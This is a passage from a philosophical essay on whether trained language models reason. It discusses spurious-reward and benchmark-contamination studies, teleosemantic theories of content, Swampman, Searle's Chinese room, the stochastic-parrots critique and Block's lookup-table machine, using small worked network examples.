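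A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding everything except the right answer quickly made the model worse.

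This is good evidence that leaked problems inflated the gains, but it doesn't show that leakage explains all of them, because long arithmetic also calls for different methods than competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave right answers when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. It couldn't have done this by recalling old answers, which suggests that it was tracking something in the problem. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code, which suggests that familiar wording triggered its best method.

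The starting scores are also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that rewarded confidence. In most of them, they say, the score before training was well below the one reported by Qwen's developers or standard evaluations, and some trained models did worse than the original model did when properly tested. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the higher scores came from prompts that included worked examples. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that even a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

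Later work has not settled on one explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy, and warns that low entropy can accompany poor solutions. Its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the test problems may still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internals and concludes that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts. However, it counts a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes what Wu and colleagues set out to test.

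Shao and colleagues have become more cautious since the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, where they said that training must somehow be bringing out useful reasoning from pre-training. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they say that gains from random rewards can be large without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends random or wrong rewards as a routine control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

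These results affect step 2 more than the other results do. Step 2 is still true of training with a correct reward, but a better score after such training doesn't show that the goal caused the improvement. Step 4 claims that goal-directed order is enough for reason, so a gain without a goal can't refute it, though it does remove one of the more tempting pieces of evidence for that claim.

### Creating an ability or eliciting it

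These experiments address a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities that the base model lacked or makes the model use abilities from pre-training more reliably. A common test gives the base model several attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raised the single-attempt chance to 90%, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, although it could already find the solution before training.

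The weakness of this test is that a language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve nearly everything, as would a program that picked tokens at random. Whether a base model "already had" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. One right answer in 20 attempts is good evidence that it did, but one in a billion is not.

The gains from entropy training, random rewards and a changed prompt all favour elicitation, because none of these methods gives the model information about which answers are right. The entropy curve also favours it, because the same model reached the same ceiling under different algorithms. But Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to anything intrinsic to reinforcement learning, and their models did better when they slowed that loss.

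The best evidence that training creates new ability comes from experiments with correct rewards. On the newly generated arithmetic, Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the base model's performance ceiling, while random and inverted rewards did not. Shao and colleagues also saw the model improve differently with correct rewards. Its use of code first rose, then fell as it became more accurate in ordinary language, which they take as a sign of real learning. The same training run may include both a quick early gain from using existing methods more often and slower, later learning that needs correct rewards.

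If elicitation accounts for most of the gain, most of the reasoning ability came from pre-training, where the goal was to predict human text, rather than from the goal of getting right answers. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that predicting text is also a goal, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero would then be much weaker evidence that a reward for right answers can produce reason.

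## Whether a history of correction can create reasons

Random rewards can raise a model's score, so a better score after training doesn't show that the goal of training produced reason. Some philosophers instead look for the connection between goals and reasons in a system's history. They hold that a process without a mind can create reasons, or internal states that act as reasons, if it keeps what works and corrects what fails. Evolution is their main example, but training a network is also a long series of corrections.

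### Reasons without reasoners

Daniel Dennett defends the boldest version of this idea in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He argues that birds build nests for a reason, to protect their young, even though neither the birds nor natural selection ever thinks of it. He writes that "there were reasons long before there were reason-representers" (quoted in *Dennett's Project*, a review of the book from the Christian Research Institute).

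Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. Dennett (2018) gives the example of a bacterium, a very efficient agent that protects itself and has many millions of parts. A biologist can often say what a part is for, but the bacterium doesn't understand its own parts, which Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". He also discusses the ornate towers of the architect Antoni Gaudí, as a review in Prospect mentions. Termites build mounds that look rather like these towers, although no termite has a plan of the whole mound.

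A free-floating rationale is more than a cause. Refraction makes a stick in water look short, but no benefit of looking short explains why this happens. Nests exist today partly because earlier nests protected young birds that inherited the habit of building them. So protection both counts in favour of building nests and helps explain why birds build them. But a bird need not treat protection as a point in favour of anything, whereas Karen did treat the cadmium in her potion that way.

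In this sense, there is a reason why the one-weight network has a weight of 0.5, namely that 0.5 gives the right answer. Dennett describes a ladder from bacteria, through creatures that learn by conditioning, to creatures that comprehend, and a history of correction by itself puts a system only near the bottom.

### How learning can make meaning matter

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tries to explain how a reason can belong to the animal itself. The book deals with a puzzle about meaning. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she sings does not help break it. If the physical properties of brain states are likewise enough to move the body, it is hard to see what their meaning contributes.

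Dretske's answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

Stich explains the theory with a rat in a cage. When a light is on, pressing a bar produces food. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but at first this state isn't connected to pressing the bar. Conditioning connects them because the state indicates the light. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light, so for Dretske it represents the light and is a belief, or close to one. The fact that it indicates the light also helps explain why it makes the rat press the bar.

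The same account applies to a network that learns to detect stripes. Suppose it has two internal units. Unit A's activation is +1 when a picture contains stripes and −1 when it doesn't, while unit B's is +1 or −1 at random. The output is $w_A A + w_B B$, and the target is +1 for stripes and −1 otherwise. Both weights start at 0.1.

1. Before training, A indicates stripes and B indicates nothing. Neither has much effect on the output.
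2. Averaged over many pictures, the gradient is $2(w_A - 1)$ for A's weight and $2w_B$ for B's. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $w_A$ to 0.28 and lowers $w_B$ to 0.08.
3. As training goes on, $w_A$ approaches 1 and $w_B$ approaches 0, so A takes control of the output.
4. When a new striped picture arrives, A's activation triggers the output. The structuring cause is the training, which gave A control because A indicated stripes. If B had been the unit that indicated stripes, B would have ended up in control.

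Larger networks also have to learn the indicators themselves. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses a version of AlexNet that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After some training, a certain pattern of activations might accompany pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda", because the pattern accompanies pandas. Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. But Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial networks.

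Learning can connect a striped picture to the answer "stripes", which is not yet reasoning, but it can also connect one belief to another. According to *Structural Content* (2022), connections that come from learning can carry content that the agent never explicitly uses in practical reasoning. The man who infers from last night's rain that the streets are wet might have such a connection, which formed because streets do get wet when it rains. It would play the same role as a belief that rain makes streets wet, without being another premise for Achilles to write down. The depressive's thought of having fun also causes a thought about suffering, but presumably not because fun had proved to be a sign of suffering. This gives Dretske a way to tell inference from mere association, though it would not satisfy Boghossian's taking condition.

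Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency, because AlexNet meets them but pursues no goal. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. On Butlin's account, an agent must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A program that learns to play a video game by reinforcement learning can meet this requirement. If a move scores nothing but leads to a position where high scores are possible, the learning rule passes credit back to the move.

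Language models that have only learned to predict text don't meet Butlin's condition, because their outputs during pre-training don't affect their later inputs. Training on checked answers, which became common after Butlin wrote, seems to meet it, because each token the model produces becomes part of its input and the score depends on the whole attempt.

If Butlin is right, a goal can belong to the finished network and not only to the training set-up. He holds that a system whose weights no longer change is still an agent if its outputs result from the right kind of learning. On this view, behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is an agent. If engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy such an agent's behaviour exactly, the second network would not be an agent. The same would be true of a language model that had only learned to imitate another model's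 solutions.

### What a state is for

Dretske requires learning because he doesn't want to credit thermostats and plants with thoughts. One of his examples is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or design could not do the same job. In Ruth Millikan's theory, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), evolution can do it.

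Millikan's central concept is proper function. A thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts, so pumping is their function. A heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective.

Millikan holds that a signal's content depends on the mechanisms that use it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call sends them into the trees. This is the right response only if a leopard is nearby, so the call represents a leopard and is false if there isn't one.

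Smoke, in contrast, can't be wrong about fire, although the two usually go together. A signal can be wrong very often and still keep its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than missing a real predator.

Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin mentions a leaking hose that goes unmended because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but that isn't its function. According to Butlin, the philosopher Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than giving a general definition.

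### Evolution, learning and gradient descent

Training a network resembles both of these processes, but it differs from them in what varies and how the correction works.

| Process | What varies | What the process corrects | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits, through mutation and the mixing of genes | The mix of traits in a population | How many offspring each organism leaves |
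| Learning in a lifetime | An animal's behaviour, and with it the connections in its brain | The habits and expectations of one animal | Reward, punishment or a failed prediction |
| Gradient descent on text | The training examples, while the program works out how to change each weight | The weights of one network | The token that came next |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | The model's attempts, through random draws | The weights of one network | A score for each attempt |

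An inherited trait is common because of effects it has already had, whereas gradient descent can set a weight by calculating the likely effects of changing it. Natural selection requires competing organisms, some of which leave more offspring than others, and nothing calculates in advance which mutation would help. Gradient descent on text needs only one network. The program raised the weight in the one-weight network from 0.1 to 0.42 without first testing 0.42, because it had calculated from the slope of the loss that a larger weight would do better.

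*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) nevertheless calls training a form of artificial selection. On this view, a set of weights gets its function from helping to lower the loss. "Selection" is a loose term here because training involves no competition between rivals, but this hardly matters if Shea is right that learning from feedback can also create functions. Butlin also thinks the analogy with natural selection is imperfect but close enough for training to create functions.

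Reinforcement learning on checked answers looks more like evolution than pre-training does, because the model produces several attempts and training favours the better ones. A score of 1 also does not show which line of a solution was responsible, just as the number of an animal's offspring does not show which trait helped it. In pre-training, by contrast, the feedback gives the right token every time.

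Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, considers this contrast less important. He argues that language models and game-playing systems both learn from evaluative feedback and differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce that feedback. He thinks their success supports a modest version of the view that people also learn through gradual correction of errors. Butlin agrees that both kinds of training can create functions, but thinks only reinforcement learning creates goals.

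### What language models learn to represent

If training creates functions, those functions depend on what the feedback responded to. Pre-training penalises a model for giving the next token too little probability, whether or not the text is true. If a story says that the Moon is made of cheese, the model is penalised less for predicting "cheese". It is therefore unclear whether pre-training can give an internal state the function of representing the Moon, or only of representing how people write about it.

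Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and a process such as learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Similarly, a language model gets its information from people who have dealt with the world or heard from somebody who had.

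Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences is the best case for the second condition. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, the training depends on how the world is. A state that helps the model give true answers can then acquire that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in a narrow domain. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, which helped it predict legal moves.

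Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language models only borrow their connection to the world from human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that the activations of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. This training follows the raters' beliefs even when they are false. If most raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training on their rankings will favour the answer that it is.

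This objection is weaker for training on checked answers. When a program runs a model's code against a set of tests, the result depends on what the code does rather than on what a rater believes about it, even if the people who wrote the tests made mistakes. Training in mathematics and programming can therefore favour states that track the problem itself.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Theories such as Millikan's explain what a state represents in a system that already makes organised use of its states, but not how that organisation comes about. In the stripe detector, the picture, the unit and the output already had their roles before training began. The argument from entropy reduction is meant to explain how reason arises from randomness, so it can't take that organisation for granted.

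Even if these theories are right, representing something is much less than reasoning about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. A reader of their blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, commented that engineers also tune the internal states of industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. A defender can accept that a temperature controller represents the temperature and still deny that it reasons, but then can't treat a history of correction as enough for reasoning.

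### A copy without a history

If having reasons depends on history, a perfect copy without that history should lack them. Donald Davidson imagined such a copy in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to write articles there. Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. It couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, for example, because it had never met them.

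Many readers have the opposite intuition. If Swampman says it is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water, it is hard to believe that no thought of water causes the movement. The case has become a standard objection to theories that make content depend on history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among its targets.

The same can happen to a network, and for a very small one it could happen in practice. If a network's only weight is 0.5 after training, setting the weight's 16 bits by coin toss will produce exactly 0.5 about once in 65,536 tries, and the resulting network will give the same outputs as the trained one. For a model with a trillion such weights, 16 trillion tosses would all have to come out right, which will never happen, but the question is the same. The chance model would solve the same problems and write the same chains of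 thought as the trained model.

When a company copies a trained model to another computer, the weights on the new machine are there because training produced them. The copy inherits that history, much as a chick inherits the history of its species. Weights set by coin tosses have no such history, even if they happen to match the trained model's bit for bit.

Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Shea's theory makes this easier to accept because it doesn't tie content to evolutionary history. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it, internal states can gain content once a system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success and failure, so Swampman could soon start to have thoughts. A chance model with frozen weights would need further training first, unless corrections during a conversation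 count as learning.

Another option is to base functions on use. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for, and that the function of each part is what it contributes to that use. The users need not know how the parts work. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about, but on this account those minerals still had the function of strengthening it. The coin-tossed weights would likewise have functions as soon as somebody used them to answer questions. But those functions would come from the users' purposes, so this doesn't help show that correction creates reasons.

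The Swampman case does not refute Dretske's explanation of the trained network. In the stripe detector, A controls the output because A indicated stripes, whereas in a chance copy A controls the output by luck. But this difference concerns how the connection arose. Both networks will give the same answer to the next picture from the same physical causes, and they are equally reliable.

This fits the repaired argument, which requires a network to reach its conclusions by tracking what supports what. The chance model would do that as well as the trained one, so it would reason too, and training would matter only as the practical way to get such a network. Anyone who holds that history is essential has to accept that one of two identical running networks may be reasoning while the other is not.

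### Properties that always occur together

Jerry Fodor objected that functions don't make a state's content definite, even in systems that have a history. Dretske had turned to functions partly to separate the causes that fix content from accidental ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, if both dogs and blows to the head can produce a state, a causal theory has to say why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

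*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses flies to explain his argument. Suppose that all flies, and only flies, are small dark flying things. A frog that evolved to catch them has a brain state that guides its tongue. The state's function could be to detect flies or to detect small dark flying things, and its evolutionary history would be the same either way.

The same problem can arise in an image classifier. Suppose that every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow and every dog stands on grass. The network has two inputs. Input $s$ is 1 for a wolf's shape and input $n$ is 1 for snow, and each is otherwise 0. The output is $w_s s + w_n n$, with a target of 1 for wolves and 0 for dogs. Any output above 0.5 counts as "wolf".

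The two inputs are always equal in training, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for snow, training stops at 0.4 and 0.6, which give a perfect score on the training pictures. But the network then labels a dog on snow as a wolf, with a score of 0.6, and a wolf on grass as a dog, with a score of 0.4. If the starting weights were swapped, it would get both right. The goal and the data are the same in both cases, so the random starting weights determine whether the network relies more on the animal or the background.

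One reply to Fodor is that two properties can always occur together but differ in what they cause. If all the iron nails in a box are rusty and no other nails are, a magnet will pick out exactly the rusty ones, but it does so because they are iron. Similarly, catching flies kept frogs alive because flies are food, not because they are dark.

This reply works, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state represents. Millikan looks at what the frog's body needs from the state, which suggests food, while Neander looks at what reliably produces it, which suggests something small, dark and moving. In the wolf classifier, both shape and snow affect the output, so even a complete causal history doesn't single out one of them as what the state represents. Some philosophers would accept this and say that the content of simple states is partly indeterminate. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the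 contents of a language model's states, if it has any, may not match human concepts at all.

If functions depend on use, the classifier has a definite function. When a nature reserve uses it to count wolves, its function is to detect wolves, and a part that responds to snow doesn't contribute to that function. This explains why we call the result an error, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about wolves.

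The practical remedy is to change the training data. If engineers add pictures of wolves on grass and dogs on snow, the only weights that fit every picture are 1 for shape and 0 for snow, and further training will move the network towards those weights. But somebody has to notice the misleading property and find pictures that lack it, and no finite set of pictures can separate every pair of properties.

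When a network is trained on checked answers, a flawed shortcut can play the same role as the snow. If the shortcut gives the right final answer on every training problem, it earns the same reward as a sound method.

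## The objection that weights are only numbers

Whether a network learns a sound method or a flawed shortcut, its weights are numbers, and some critics think that is reason enough to deny that it reasons. *They're Made Out of Weights* (Leiter, 2026) is a short story about this disbelief. One speaker reports that researchers opened up a language model and found only numbers, with no dictionary, grammar rules or "little man". The other keeps asking what does the thinking, and keeps hearing that the weights do. The story is based on Terry Bisson's "They're Made Out of Meat", in which aliens can't believe that humans think with meat, so readers who know the original will suspect that the disbelief is misplaced.

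The objection that weights are "only numbers" can mean several things. It can mean that no single number could reason, that handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them, that the model only repeats statistics, that a stored list of answers would do just as well, or that a file on a disk does nothing. A reply that works against one of these may not work against another.

### Leibniz's mill

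In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged so that a person could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, not to a machine. Inside a language model, the visitor would see multiplications instead of cogs. Viewing every weight in Xiaomi's larger model, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years.

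People often shorten this to the claim that no single weight reasons. That is true, but a whole can do things that none of its parts can do. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, and a network should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a + b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \quad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If one is 1, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 0. No single unit of this kind could compute the function from the two inputs, and none of the weights (five 1s and a −2) means "exactly one".

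Leibniz's own argument is stronger than the short version. He held that even complete knowledge of the parts and their movements would leave perception unexplained. The small network leaves nothing unexplained, because anyone who follows the sums can see why it picks out the right cases. The force of the objection therefore depends largely on whether reasoning is more like the small network's task or more like perception. If reasoning is tracking what supports what, a full account of the computation could in principle show why a conclusion changes when its support changes. With a trillion weights, people would first have to find larger patterns in them, as interpretability researchers try to do. If reasoning requires conscious awareness, as Boghossian thinks, Leibniz's problem returns, and pointing out that wholes differ from their parts does not solve it.

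The reply from composition is also only a defense against the objection. It shows that a network might reason even though no single weight does, but it does not show that any network reasons. Being made of many parts is not enough for reasoning, since a heap of sand cannot reason any more than its grains can.

### Searle's room

John Searle's objection concerns whole systems. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he uses the rulebook to match shapes and pass back other shapes. If the rulebook is good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't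 enough for understanding.

One of Searle's examples requires an inference. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate it works out that he probably didn't, although the story doesn't say so. Searle in his room can hand back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that anyone has asked about a hamburger.

For a modern language model, the rulebook would contain weights, and Searle would be doing arithmetic. At one multiplication a second, he would need more than 1,300 years to produce a single token from Xiaomi's larger model, which has 42 billion active weights. The argument doesn't depend on speed, but nobody can really picture this process, which is a reason to be careful with intuitions about it.

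According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the paper and the batches of writing, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle's head would then contain two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the first system's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about the second. Searle thinks this assumes what it should prove. He argues that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good. If input, output and a program between them were enough for a mind, the stomach would have one too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

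I think each side correctly identifies the other's mistake. Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it, any more than one hidden unit's limits are the network's limits. But good answers alone don't show that the system understands. Theories of representation are the obvious candidate for settling the question, because they explain what gives an internal state its content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories and finds that language models meet their criteria fairly well.

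In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue, by contrast, that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "He did not eat it" hasn't stated a conclusion. But their argument concerns the output, and a model's internal states could still track the story even if its words meant something only to the reader. Whether a model can have intentions is also disputed, since Butlin's account of agency allows a network trained by reinforcement learning to have goals.

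Some reasoning doesn't seem to need understanding. From "all wugs are daxes" and "this is a wug", anyone can conclude "this is a dax" without knowing what a wug is. Searle's room could handle inferences like this using only the shapes of the symbols. The hamburger question is different because its answer depends on how people treat burned food, and a system that gets such questions right must have that information in some form.

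### Parrots

The best-known complaint that models only repeat statistics comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together and with no reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means involving chance. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the passage.

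The parrot objection combines a claim about training with a claim about what the trained model does. The claim about training is correct for pre-training, where the loss depends only on the next token. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) points out that the claim about the trained model doesn't follow. Engineers train the model to reduce its errors in predicting strings of text, but the processing that achieves this needn't be mere string matching. Someone predicting the next line of a detective novel does better by working out who committed the crime. Chalmers grants that the language models of the time often contradicted themselves and made things up, so he treats the objection as a challenge to build models that represent the world more robustly.

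A model can't just replay frequencies from its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens, and Xiaomi's 30 trillion training tokens contain at most $3 \times 10^{13}$ of them, or one in ten billion. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but sensible sentences of ordinary length are usually new too, and the model still has to give probabilities for what comes after them. The linguist Csaba Veres calls language models "corpus models", meaning models of their training text and not of a language. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that engineers train these models to predict text outside the training data, which they can do well only by picking up some of the conventions that produced it.

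None of this shows that what models learn is reasoning. Floridi and colleagues accept that models recombine known pieces in new ways, but they call this statistical inference. They focus on abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring a possible cause from an effect, such as overnight rain from a wet lawn. In one of their examples, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee, and asks what might have happened. The model's output gives two possible explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee and hit his head or that he fainted and dropped the cup, followed by a statement that the spill makes slipping plausible.

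On their account, this resembles a detective's reasoning only because the model has reproduced the way people write explanations. It proposes hypotheses without checking them against the world. It also tends to offer an explanation where a careful person would say that more information is needed.

Floridi and colleagues' example supports a better criticism than the model's failure to check. The model cites the spilled coffee as evidence that Bob slipped, but he would also have spilled it if he had fainted with the cup in his hand. The answer looks like weighing evidence, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The failure to check is a weaker criticism because a detective who hears about Bob over the telephone can't check anything either, and can still reason about which explanation fits. When models do check something, by running code or searching the web, Floridi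 and colleagues count this as support for their view because the model needed help, but by that standard a detective who sends for a laboratory report isn't reasoning either.

Floridi and colleagues also cite some evidence about particular models, such as a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for criticism. Such results can go out of date, and Floridi and colleagues expect models' explanations to become harder to tell from human ones. The underlying process would still differ. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire, they say, while a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire".

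One can partly test this difference. If the text says that the smoke comes from a machine on a theatre stage, a system that only associates "smoke" with "fire" would still favour "fire", whereas a system that tracks what smoke is evidence of should change its answer. A model that passes could still rely on a further association with theatres, so one such case proves little. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over "shallow pattern matching" to disagreements about what language and cognition are, which helps explain why the same results rarely persuade both sides.

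### Does a Markov kernel exclude reasoning?

Højer states the statistical objection mathematically by describing a language model as an implicit Markov kernel. A Markov kernel assigns each possible state a probability distribution over what comes next. For example, a crude weather forecast might give sun 80% and rain 20% after a sunny day, and sun 40% and rain 60% after a rainy day. Mathematicians call this process memoryless because the forecast depends only on today's weather.

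A language model's state is its input text, $x$, up to some maximum length. The kernel, $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, is the distribution over the next token that the weights $\theta$ produce. Højer calls it implicit because the network computes the probabilities as needed rather than storing them.

He then says what logical consistency would look like in such a kernel. One requirement is that the output should hardly change when someone rewords the input in a way that preserves its logic:

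$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

Here $t(x)$ is the reworded input and $V$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the box from the cellar where all boxes are locked, a model might answer "locked" with a probability of 0.95 and "open" with 0.05. If replacing "cellar" with "garage" changes these to 0.90 and 0.10, then $V$ is 0.05.

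The other requirement concerns a rule $r$, such as modus ponens. When $y$ follows from $x$ by the rule, the model should give $y$ a high probability:

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

For the two box problems, $\delta_r$ is 0.10, because the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.90. Small values of $\epsilon_T$ and $\delta_r$ would show that a model's kernel is stable, but Højer doesn't think they would show that the model reasons.

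Describing a system as a Markov kernel doesn't rule out that it reasons. A program that applies modus ponens without error assigns a probability of 1 to the correct conclusion from its premises and 0 to everything else. This program is also a Markov kernel, with $\epsilon_T$ and $\delta_r$ both zero. Someone may deny that it reasons, but they need a different ground, because a kernel gives only the probability of each output for each input and leaves open how the system gets from one to the other. "Memoryless" is also misleading here, because the state can include a full page of working that the model can use.

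Højer's complaint that pre-training doesn't enforce consistency is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on kernels. Experimenters keep finding inconsistencies in language models, and this is a real difference between them and theorem provers. But the person in Broome's example, who adds up a long column more than once and gets slightly different totals, has no guarantee of consistency either and is still reasoning. How far a model falls short of consistency is an empirical question, and Højer plans to study it by training small networks on artificial text whose logic he controls.

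### Block's table

A language model has a limited vocabulary and a maximum text length, so its kernel has a finite number of states. In principle, one could write it out as a table with a row for every possible text. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this sort in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block imagines that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine could respond sensibly in any conversation for an hour, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process behind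 it, a view he calls psychologism.

No one could build such a table for a language model. For prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of this sentence, and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of entries is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 95 trillion entries. A computer that had added a billion billion entries every second since the Big Bang would by now have filled in fewer than one in $10^{58}$ of them.

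Most of these prompts are nonsense, and Block's machine needs answers only for the sensible ones. If ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of 20 tokens. At two bytes each, the answers would take up 200 million terabytes, which is enormous but not absurd. The same assumption gives $10^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens, and people routinely type longer prompts than that.

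A trained network therefore can't be a table of this kind. It has to answer far more prompts than its 16 trillion bits could store, so it must use the same weights for many of them. One of Leiter's speakers says that nothing in the model is looked up, and for most prompts that is right. But networks store some text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the problems in a well-known mathematics test word for word, and on those problems it may have relied more on stored text than on reasoning.

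Block's argument holds even if his machine is too large for our universe, because he is attacking a definition. If reasoning meant only giving the right answers, his machine would reason in any universe with room for it, and he needs only that we can conceive of such a universe. Smaller tables do exist in ours. A table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, fits easily on a phone, and gives the same answers as a program that adds numbers in that range.

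The table and the program differ in how their answers depend on one another. Changing the table's entry for 417 + 358 doesn't affect its entry for 418 + 358, but a mistake in the program's rule for carrying a 1 spoils both sums and many thousands of others. So researchers who can damage a system or look inside it can learn things about how it works that its correct answers don't show.

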